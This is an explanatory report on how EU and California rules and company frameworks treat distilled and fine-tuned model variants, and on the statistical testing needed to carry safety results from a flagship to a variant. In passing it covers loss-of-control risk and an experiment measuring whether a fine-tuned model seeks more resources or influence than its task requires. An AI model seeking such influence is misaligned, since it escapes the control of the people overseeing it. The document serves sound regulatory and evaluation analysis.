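A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data is rarely legally required to publish safety results for it. Developers of flagship models have more duties, but most concern severe risks, and developers can often meet them for a smaller model by relying on tests of the larger one. The table summarizes the main rules in the European Union and California, and the companies' own frameworks.

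| Rules | Do they cover a variant? | May the developer reuse another model's results? | What must be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Usually, if the flagship's developer made it; seldom, if a customer did | Yes, under the conditions in the Code of Practice | A summary of the training data |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, for variants of the most advanced models | Yes, if the variant is "similarly safe or safer" | A summary of the risk report, but not for a "similarly safe or safer" variant |
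| California's SB 53 | Yes, if it is a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Depends largely on the developer's own framework | A transparency report |
| Company frameworks | The company decides | Usually, if the company finds no material change | Mostly the company's choice |

### Which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and offers it under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that the model also poses "systemic risk". The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce severe risks,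 report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2, 2026, so they are fully in force for newer models in December 2026. For models put on the EU market before August 2, 2025, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply. GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, released in April 2025, should fall into that group.

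The Act requires providers to publish only a summary of the training content, not anything like a system card. They must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. A business that builds a product on a small model without a card can therefore still ask for documentation, even though the public cannot.

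Whether a small model must meet the stricter duties depends on whether it counts as a separate model. The European Commission starts a model's "lifecycle" at the large pre-training run and treats everything the provider does afterwards as work on the same model. It chose this broad definition because distillation and similar techniques make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The law firm Orrick concludes in *EU Commission* (2025) that later development by the original provider is "never a new model".

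A provider that distils a small model from a covered flagship would therefore probably have the same duties for both, even if the distillation took little compute. A smaller model in the same family with its own large pre-training run would start a new lifecycle, and the Commission would judge it by its own compute. OpenAI has not disclosed which of these describes Luna, so outsiders can't tell which rule applies to it. The guidelines are also not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

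### When the EU Code lets results carry over

Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models (European Commission, *GPAI code of practice*). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out when such a provider may treat one model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another. The provider has to make the case separately for each severe risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

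The comparison needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or the provider has fully assessed it, found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for these rules.
2. The provider knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models.
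3. There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition lets a provider rely on an old model that never went through the Code's assessment. This exception should matter less over time, because a model from mid-2025 is a useful upper bound only for fairly weak variants. The second condition makes it hard to rely on a competitor's model, because a company that trains a student model on a rival's answers would need all the information required for a full assessment of the rival's model, including its weights.

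The variant then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. After looking for possible risks, the provider does not foresee a materially different way in which the variant could cause the harm.
2. The variant scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
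3. The provider knows of no difference, for example in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

The benchmark condition is stricter than a comparison of averages. If $s_{B,j}$ is the variant's score on benchmark $j$, $s_{A,j}$ the reference model's and $\varepsilon$ the margin of error, it requires

$$s_{B,j} \le s_{A,j} + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every relevant } j$$

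Suppose a variant is clearly weaker than the reference model but has a one-in-five chance of beating it on any single benchmark by luck. With ten independent benchmarks and no margin, the variant would score no higher than the reference model on all ten only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent, of the time. Some margin is therefore necessary, but the Code gives no figure for it, and a provider that sets a generous margin could miss a real increase in capability.

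The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the margin. Samwald and colleagues require only "relevant" benchmarks in the July 2025 document. The web copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The web copy's wording is better because general scores alone can miss a gain in one dangerous field.

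Gemini 3.6 Flash would be a difficult case because it scores 21 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on MLE-Bench, and the Code's description of loss of control includes models that autonomously create or improve other AI systems. To use 3.1 Pro as the reference model for that risk, Google would have to argue either that MLE-Bench covers too little of AI research to be a relevant benchmark or that the gain is minor. The first argument seems more plausible.

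For GPT-5.6 Luna, the condition on safeguards would be harder to meet than the one on benchmarks. Luna is weaker than Sol at hacking but lacks the activation classifiers that OpenAI uses on Sol. OpenAI would have to conclude that the lack of these classifiers does not materially increase the risk, and Luna's lower scores alone would not be enough to support that conclusion.

### What the provider no longer has to do

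A provider that meets these conditions doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk before release, and it doesn't have to give outside researchers free access for testing afterwards. If the variant qualifies for every identified risk, the provider also doesn't have to update its report every six months. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. Once the developer has shown that Opus is safe and given the other two similar safeguards, it has few specific tasks left for Sonnet and Haiku.

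This is a sensible way to save effort, but it also reduces what the public can see. The provider must justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office, including how both models meet their conditions. For a "similarly safe or safer" model, it does not have to publish even a summary of that report. For other models, the Code requires a public summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. A provider could therefore comply fully while giving customers only a one-sentence claim of "no material increase".

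The conditions also cover only severe risks. A small model that overwrites files more often, or gives worse answers to people in distress, could still qualify if those faults do not affect the risks the provider has identified.

If the reference model loses its status, for example after new evidence that its risks are unacceptable, the provider has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. Six months is a long time for small models, and a provider could replace a variant before the deadline without ever fully assessing it.

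The rules are stricter when a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the case for the model's safety, because the provider must then complete a new assessment before releasing the change. Samwald and colleagues list further post-training, new tools and more computation per answer as changes that can have this effect. A "pro" setting can therefore require a new assessment even though it uses the same weights.

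### When a customer's fine-tuned model counts as a new model

When a different company modifies the model, the European Commission considers that company the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token of training data. If a model has $N$ parameters and its developer trained it on $D_0$ tokens, a customer who updates all the weights using $D_m$ tokens uses this share of the original compute:

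$$\frac{6ND_m}{6ND_0} = \frac{D_m}{D_0}$$

Suppose the original model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. A retailer fine-tunes it with three passes through 9,000 customer messages of 500 tokens each. That is 13.5 million tokens and about $8.1 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or 0.00007 per cent of the original compute. The retailer would have to train on more than 6.7 trillion tokens to become the provider of a new model under this test.

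Customers often don't know how much compute the original training took. If they can't estimate it, the threshold under the guidelines becomes a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model. The higher threshold is about 400,000 times the compute the retailer would use.

A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new one does too, and the company must also meet the duties for severe risks. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

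The test has the considerable advantage of sparing thousands of small businesses from rules meant for AI developers, but it doesn't reliably show whether a model's behaviour has changed. Training on the same number of harmless examples made most of Wang and colleagues' models less safe, so training with less than a millionth of the original compute can make a model less safe.

The Commission's reasoning leaves some responsibility with the original developer. The Commission set the threshold at the point where it thinks the original developer can no longer reasonably foresee how a modification will change the severe risks, which implies that the developer should anticipate the effects of smaller changes. The Code supports this reading by requiring safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. But a developer that protects its model against such attacks may not have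 tested how the model behaves after ordinary fine-tuning, such as a month of training on a shop's e-mails.

It is less clear who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's interface. The Commission explains in a footnote that control over the weights may help determine this. OpenAI hosts the models that customers fine-tune on its service, so OpenAI might count as the modifier, and the fine-tuned version might remain part of its own model. The Commission leaves this to be decided case by case.

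### California's rules on modified models

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the developer must publish the report before deployment. A rule like this would prohibit a developer from publishing the report for a covered model a month after release, which is when OpenAI published its results for GPT-4.1.

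The law as enacted defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer has to count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so it can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

SB 53's wording fits an updated flagship better than a small model. If a developer trains a frontier model further and substantially changes what it can do, the result is clearly a modified version. A smaller model with its own weights may not be a version of the flagship, even if they share a family name. In that case, SB 53 would cover it only if its own training exceeded the threshold.

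The law also covers only a narrow range of harms. Goodwin summarises catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Most of the behavioural results that differ between a flagship and its variants, such as errors in health answers, fall outside this definition.

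All frontier developers must publish transparency reports. Large ones, which the law firm ZwillGen describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A large developer's own rules therefore largely determine whether it may reuse a flagship's results for a variant.

California has an older and broader law on training data. The opening summary of the California Legislature's *SB 53* describes it as requiring developers to publish documentation of the data used to train any generative AI system, or substantial modification of one, that they make available to Californians. The law could cover a small variant far below the frontier threshold, though it would require documentation only of the variant's data, not its safety tests.

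### Who decides whether a change is large enough

Under the companies' own frameworks, each company makes this decision itself. Google decides what counts as a "material" increase, OpenAI chose which tests to repeat for GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic chose to rate Claude Haiku 4.5 separately.

The EU Code requires signatories to have more explicit frameworks, which must describe and justify the points at which they will run extra "lighter-touch" tests during a model's life. A company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access, for example. The results help it decide whether to carry out a full assessment. The frameworks must also define measurable risk levels, and the company must allow a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

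Google's own procedure is similar, but under the Code the AI Office receives the framework without redactions and can question the company's reasoning. California also has a check, because a large developer that ignores its published framework breaks the law. How well this works depends on how specific the framework is. It is easy to tell when a company has broken a promise to reassess after any gain of five points on a named test, but a company that promised to reassess after a "material" gain has much more room to defend itself. The law may therefore encourage companies to keep their rules vague.

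### A small model distilled from a covered flagship

Suppose a flagship took $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, so both the EU and California cover it. Its answers then serve as training data for a student with 8 billion parameters. The student starts with new weights and trains on 1 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{12} = 4.8 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

This is about 1/4,000 of the flagship's compute and less than half of the EU's lowest threshold. The student model's legal position depends mainly on who trained it.

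| Question | The flagship's developer made it | Another company made it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the EU treat it as a model with systemic risk? | Probably, as part of the flagship's lifecycle | Probably not, unless its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models |
| Can its maker use the flagship as a safe reference model? | Yes, if it meets the Code's conditions | No, without full access to the flagship |
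| Does California require a transparency report? | Only if it counts as a modified version of the flagship | Probably not |
| Who decides whether it needs new tests? | The developer, under its framework | The other company |

The first answer for the developer is the least certain because, although the Commission's mention of distillation suggests that the student belongs to the flagship's lifecycle, the developer could argue that the student had its own pre-training run. The other company's student was trained with fewer than $10^{23}$ operations, but it could still count as an ordinary general-purpose model because the Commission makes an exception for models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

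The other company might start from an existing open model, as DeepSeek did. If DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 samples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would be 4 billion tokens. That would exceed a third of the original compute only if the open model had been trained on fewer than 12 billion tokens. Even the 1-billion-parameter student in the study by He and colleagues had been trained on 4 trillion tokens before distillation. The test also counts only the open model's training as the original compute, not the teacher's, although the new skills came from the teacher.

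### Is compute still a good measure of risk?

Compute thresholds are practical. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but developers can estimate it fairly easily and know roughly how much they will use before training starts. A small company can tell at once that the strictest rules don't apply to it, without hiring biologists or security experts to test its model. Thresholds also exempt low-risk releases, so the few available experts can focus on the strongest models.

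Distillation weakens the link between compute and ability. The threshold is based on the assumption that a developer needs a lot of compute to make a dangerous model, but a student model benefits from compute that someone else has already used to train the teacher. Tang and Yang's experiments suggest that the student benefits most in multi-step skills.

The threshold can also cover too many models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the chairs who led the drafting warn that hundreds of models may exceed $10^{25}$ operations within a few years, although they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They suggest that the Commission raise the threshold or explore measures based on capability. Raising it would exempt large but unremarkable models, but would still leave out powerful student models below it.

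The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. But this standard rises as the best models improve, and the Commission confirms that it is not a fixed level of ability. OpenAI's thresholds are fixed, so Luna can be rated High even though Sol is stronger. A similar model that another company made by distillation could be just as dangerous as Luna but too far behind the frontier for the Commission to designate.

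The California Legislature anticipated this gap in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. Such legislation could cover any model distilled from a covered flagship if the distillation cost more than a set amount. But regulators would need to know which teacher model the developer had used, and Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose this. Legislators could instead keep compute as a first filter and add a short set of dangerous-capability tests for smaller models with strong general scores. Testing would cost developers more than counting operations, but it would identify a dangerous student model even if its developer did not disclose the teacher.

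## What evidence would justify carrying a result over

The EU Code lets a variant score very slightly higher than its reference model on a benchmark, but it doesn't specify the exact margin or a minimum number of test questions. Medical researchers make comparisons like this with a standard method called non-inferiority testing. They use it when a new treatment has another advantage, such as fewer side effects, and only needs to be about as effective as the old one. A small AI model is a similar case, because customers choose it for its price and speed and need to know that it isn't much less safe than the flagship.

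### Testing for "not much worse"

In an ordinary trial, researchers start by assuming that two treatments are equally good and look for evidence of a difference. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) explains that in a non-inferiority trial, researchers start by assuming that the new treatment is worse by more than a set margin, and need enough evidence to reject that assumption.

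Suppose a developer has a flagship called Heron and distils a variant, Heron Mini, from it (both are hypothetical). Let $p_A$ be the share of difficult prompts on which Heron produces forbidden content, $p_B$ the share for Mini, and $d$ the margin. The two hypotheses are

$$H_0: p_B - p_A \ge d \qquad\qquad H_1: p_B - p_A < d$$

The developer tests both models and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true difference. If the limit is below $d$, it can reject $H_0$ and treat Mini as not materially worse. If both models really have the same violation rate, $p$, the approximate number of prompts needed for each model is

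$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, which limits the chance of passing a model that is worse by the full margin to 5 per cent. A $z_\beta$ of 0.842 gives an equally safe model an 80 per cent chance of passing. Together they make $(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2$ about 6.18. For a violation rate of 5 per cent and a margin of 2 percentage points,

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 6.18}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

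If Heron then breaks the rules on 73 of 1,470 prompts and Mini on 81, the difference is about 0.5 points and the upper limit is 1.9 points, so Mini passes. With 85 violations, the limit would be 2.2 points and Mini would fail, although its measured rate would be only 0.8 points higher than Heron's. Failing would show only that the developer has not ruled out Mini being 2 points worse.

Rare failures need much larger tests. For a violation rate of 0.1 per cent and a margin of 0.1 points,

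$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 \times 6.18}{0.001^2} \approx 12{,}350$$

OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce harassment at a rate of 8.6 per 100,000 turns. To show that Luna's rate is less than double that, OpenAI would need about 144,000 conversations per model. This is only a rough estimate, because each model would produce about 12 violations and the formula used works best with more.

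The margin has to suit the harm. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses 2 percentage points, as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision. That is reasonable for a failure rate of 5 per cent, but it would allow a rate of 0.1 per cent to rise 21-fold. The developer also has to choose the margin before seeing the results, or it could pick one that the variant happens to meet.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

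A small test often finds no significant difference because it has too few prompts to detect one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on correct medical advice and tested it on 35 harmful prompts from a standard test set. The model refused 87.1 per cent of them before fine-tuning and 78.6 per cent afterwards. A fall of 8.5 points would matter to most customers, but the test was too small to distinguish it from chance variation. Kaplan calculated that 35 prompts could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many prompts, so detecting a change of 2 points would take roughly 1,100 to 4,600 prompts.

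Medical researchers have often made the same mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence only because an ordinary test had found no significant difference.

A perfect score on a small test can also mislead. A model that breaks the rules on 3 per cent of prompts still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 prompts without a violation.

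### Running the same prompts on both models

A developer can reduce the number of prompts by giving both models the same ones. Some prompts are harder than others, and a shared set stops one model from getting an easier test by luck. Prompts on which both models fail, or both succeed, then add no noise to the comparison. If $q$ is the share of prompts on which exactly one model fails, the formula becomes

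$$n = \frac{q(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

If Heron and Mini each fail on 5 per cent of prompts, and half of each model's failures are on prompts where the other also fails, $q$ is 5 per cent and $n$ falls from 1,470 to about 770. If the two models' failures are unrelated, $n$ does not fall.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for comparing models and gives a general formula for the saving. In his example, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and he says this reduces the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half. Developers can also overestimate the saving. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common error with sample-size calculators, in which users adjust the variance of one model's score instead of the variance of the difference and get a sample half as large as it should be.

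The prompts also need to differ from one another. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question in two of his tests but treated them as one unit in the statistics, because a model tends to answer all six similarly. A set of 1,470 prompts made by rewording 245 questions therefore provides much less information than 1,470 separate questions.

Kaplan argues that when the same judge grades both models, its mistakes largely cancel out if it makes the same mistakes on each. In his tests, the judge accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the noise, so adding questions would have helped more than improving the judge. The mistakes may cancel less fully between a flagship and a much smaller model, because their answers can differ in length and style.

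An overall rate can hide changes that offset each other. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, discusses an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The typical net change in a model's score was 0.7 points, while scores on individual questions changed by an average of 6.8 points. A variant could get better at refusing violent content and worse at handling conversations about self-harm, with no change in its overall rate. If the violation rate is 5 per cent in each of ten categories, a developer needs about 1,470 prompts per category, or 14,700 in all, to rule out a 2-point increase in each.

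### What to repeat and what to inherit

Not every result needs a test of this size. The table sets out what would be reasonable for each kind.

| Result | Evidence needed for the variant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability, with a stronger reference model clearly below the threshold | A short test in the same field, then inheritance | The reference model's ability is an upper bound |
| Any result, if only the product name or hardware has changed | A small repeat sample | The weights and safeguards are the same, so the sample only has to catch mistakes |
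| Refusals, honesty and other behaviour after new training | A full repeat | Training can change behaviour without changing ability |
| Behaviour at a different reasoning setting | A full repeat | The same weights can behave differently |
| Protection by different classifiers or other safeguards | A full repeat | The earlier result applies to the safeguards in that test |

The short capability test still needs enough questions to show that the variant is weaker. With 60 questions, as in OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, and scores of about 84 per cent, separate runs on the two models could rule out only a lead of about 17 points or more for the variant. That may be enough if the reference model is far below the threshold and the variant scores much lower on the test, but not if the two models' scores are close.

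A repeat sample of about 235 prompts is enough to rule out a large change, such as an increase from 5 to 10 per cent. A sample that small is reasonable when a developer moves an unchanged model to new hardware, because the developer already has good reason to expect the same behaviour. Retraining the model removes that reason, and a few hundred prompts would miss many of the changes that matter.

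*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends assessing safety separately from capability after each update, including when a developer merges the weights of several models. A good account of how a developer built a product can't replace this assessment. Reynolds gives the example of legal research tools whose vendors claimed that their design made them free of hallucinations. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of queries.

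Kaplan's main experiment shows why the reasoning setting matters. He fine-tuned the Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it would seek more resources or influence than its task required. With reasoning on, it answered about as well as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the safe answer 30 percentage points less often than that version. He tested only two small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial ones. But a flagship's results with reasoning on would be poor evidence about a cheap variant that customers run with reasoning off.

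The software around a model can matter as much as its weights. *Safety Under Scaffolding* looks at three kinds of scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work, for instance by dividing a task among several copies. Only 4 of 12 comparisons showed equivalence within 2 points, and two of the scaffolds changed the result on a test of social bias by about 8 points.

### Recording where a model came from

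Customers also need to know which model a result belongs to. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for models with downloadable weights. On it, developers would name the base model, its exact version, and any other model that shaped the new one through distillation, synthetic data or AI feedback. They would also state whether the other model influenced abilities, style or refusals and, if possible, what share of the training data came from it.

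The template has a five-item checklist on heritage and evaluation after a change. The developer ticks a box if it has

- tested safety after adding synthetic data
- tested safety after distillation or preference tuning
- evaluated the influence of the earlier model's safety training
- compared the new model's safety with the base model's
- checked whether safety had got worse.

Chae and colleagues limit the results in a card to one specific release. Anyone who changes the model should update or replace the card and state which parts are still valid. This would be a clear improvement, because, as *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes, cards for derived models often just extend the base model's card.

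The checklist's weakness is that benchmark results are optional. A developer could tick the last box after a 35-prompt test that would miss most changes that matter in practice. Chae and colleagues also did not design the template for closed models that customers use through a developer's interface, although all five questions would be just as useful for Luna.

The reporting standard for chemical and biological capability tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) would help fill these gaps. Developers would name the exact version tested, list the safeguards active during the test, and report the uncertainty and the number of runs. They would also explain what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, which would be useful alongside a claim of "no material increase".

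*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that collects results from many sources and matches the different names used for the same model. It covers 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results. At least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5 per cent of combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2 per cent of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers can seldom check a developer's figure against anyone else's.

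An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable record of a model's components, such as its base model, datasets and licences. It could let software trace a derived model back through several generations, but only if developers fill it in. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that records generated from Hugging Face pages had all the required structure but little information about limitations or responsible use. Declared origins are also incomplete. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that developers' declarations omitted 86 of 155 patterns of model reuse.

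### A specimen entry

An entry for Heron Mini could combine its test results with the record of its origin. The figures are invented, but the confidence limits are calculated from them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Heron Mini, build of November 3, 2026; reasoning off by default |
| Origin | New weights, trained partly on Heron's answers, followed by separate safety training |
| Reference model | Heron, build of September 12, 2026 |
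| Margin | 2 points, set on October 1, before testing |
| Repeated: forbidden content, reasoning off | 1,470 prompts on each model. Heron 5.0%, Mini 5.5%; increase of at most 1.9 points |
| Repeated: forbidden content, reasoning on | Same prompts. Heron 3.1%, Mini 3.3%; increase of at most 1.3 points |
| Inherited: long cyberattack test | Heron was well below the threshold. On 200 shorter cybersecurity tasks, Heron solved 62% and Mini 41% |
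| Safeguards that differ | A topic classifier replaces Heron's activation classifier. On 500 dangerous requests, Heron's caught 94% and Mini's 88% |
| Not tested | Conversations of more than 50 turns; versions fine-tuned by customers |
| Entry expires | When the weights, safeguards or default reasoning setting change |

The entry fits on one page and includes the unfavourable result that Mini's classifier misses 12 per cent of dangerous requests, twice Heron's rate. A customer with a public chatbot might therefore add its own filter or pay for the larger model.

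### Cost, secrecy and worn-out tests

Developers that release many variants should still be able to test each one this thoroughly, because automated tests on a small model are cheap to run. At Luna's price, the input for 12,350 prompts of 500 tokens each would cost about $1.24, plus the cost of the answers and grading. Writing thousands of different prompts is harder, but a developer can reuse them for every variant or draw on past conversations, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulations. The most expensive tests mostly measure capability, so a developer can often carry their results over.

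An individual who publishes a fine-tuned model has a smaller budget. Chae and colleagues recommend at least a spot check of the most important safety scenarios after any fine-tuning. Even a test of 235 prompts would be useful if the model's card stated that a test that small could rule out only a large change.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because competitors could learn from a detailed account of how a developer makes its small models. The specimen entry reveals that Mini learned from Heron's answers, but not which prompts the developer used or how it filtered the results. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give more sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. Their main concern is information that could help attackers, but the same arrangement could protect trade secrets. Outsiders may also be able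 to check some claims about a model's origin. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) presents a method for confirming that one model was fine-tuned from another, mainly for models with downloadable weights.

Test sets also become less reliable over time, because their prompts can leak into training data. In distillation, a student model may also learn from its teacher's answers to the same prompts. It could then do well on the test without being equally safe elsewhere. To address this, the developer can write new prompts for each comparison and run them on both the reference model and the derived one. Since both models take the new test, the scores don't need to be comparable with those in an old card.

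If a test is so easy that nearly every model refuses every prompt, an unsafe variant will pass too. Schumi and Wittes describe the same danger in medicine, where a badly run trial can miss real differences and make an inferior treatment look as good as the old one. A developer can check for this by including a model that it has deliberately made less safe. Kaplan did so by training models on data containing known proportions of harmful advice. If the test can't distinguish the less safe model from the original, a pass is little evidence that the variant is as safe as the original.
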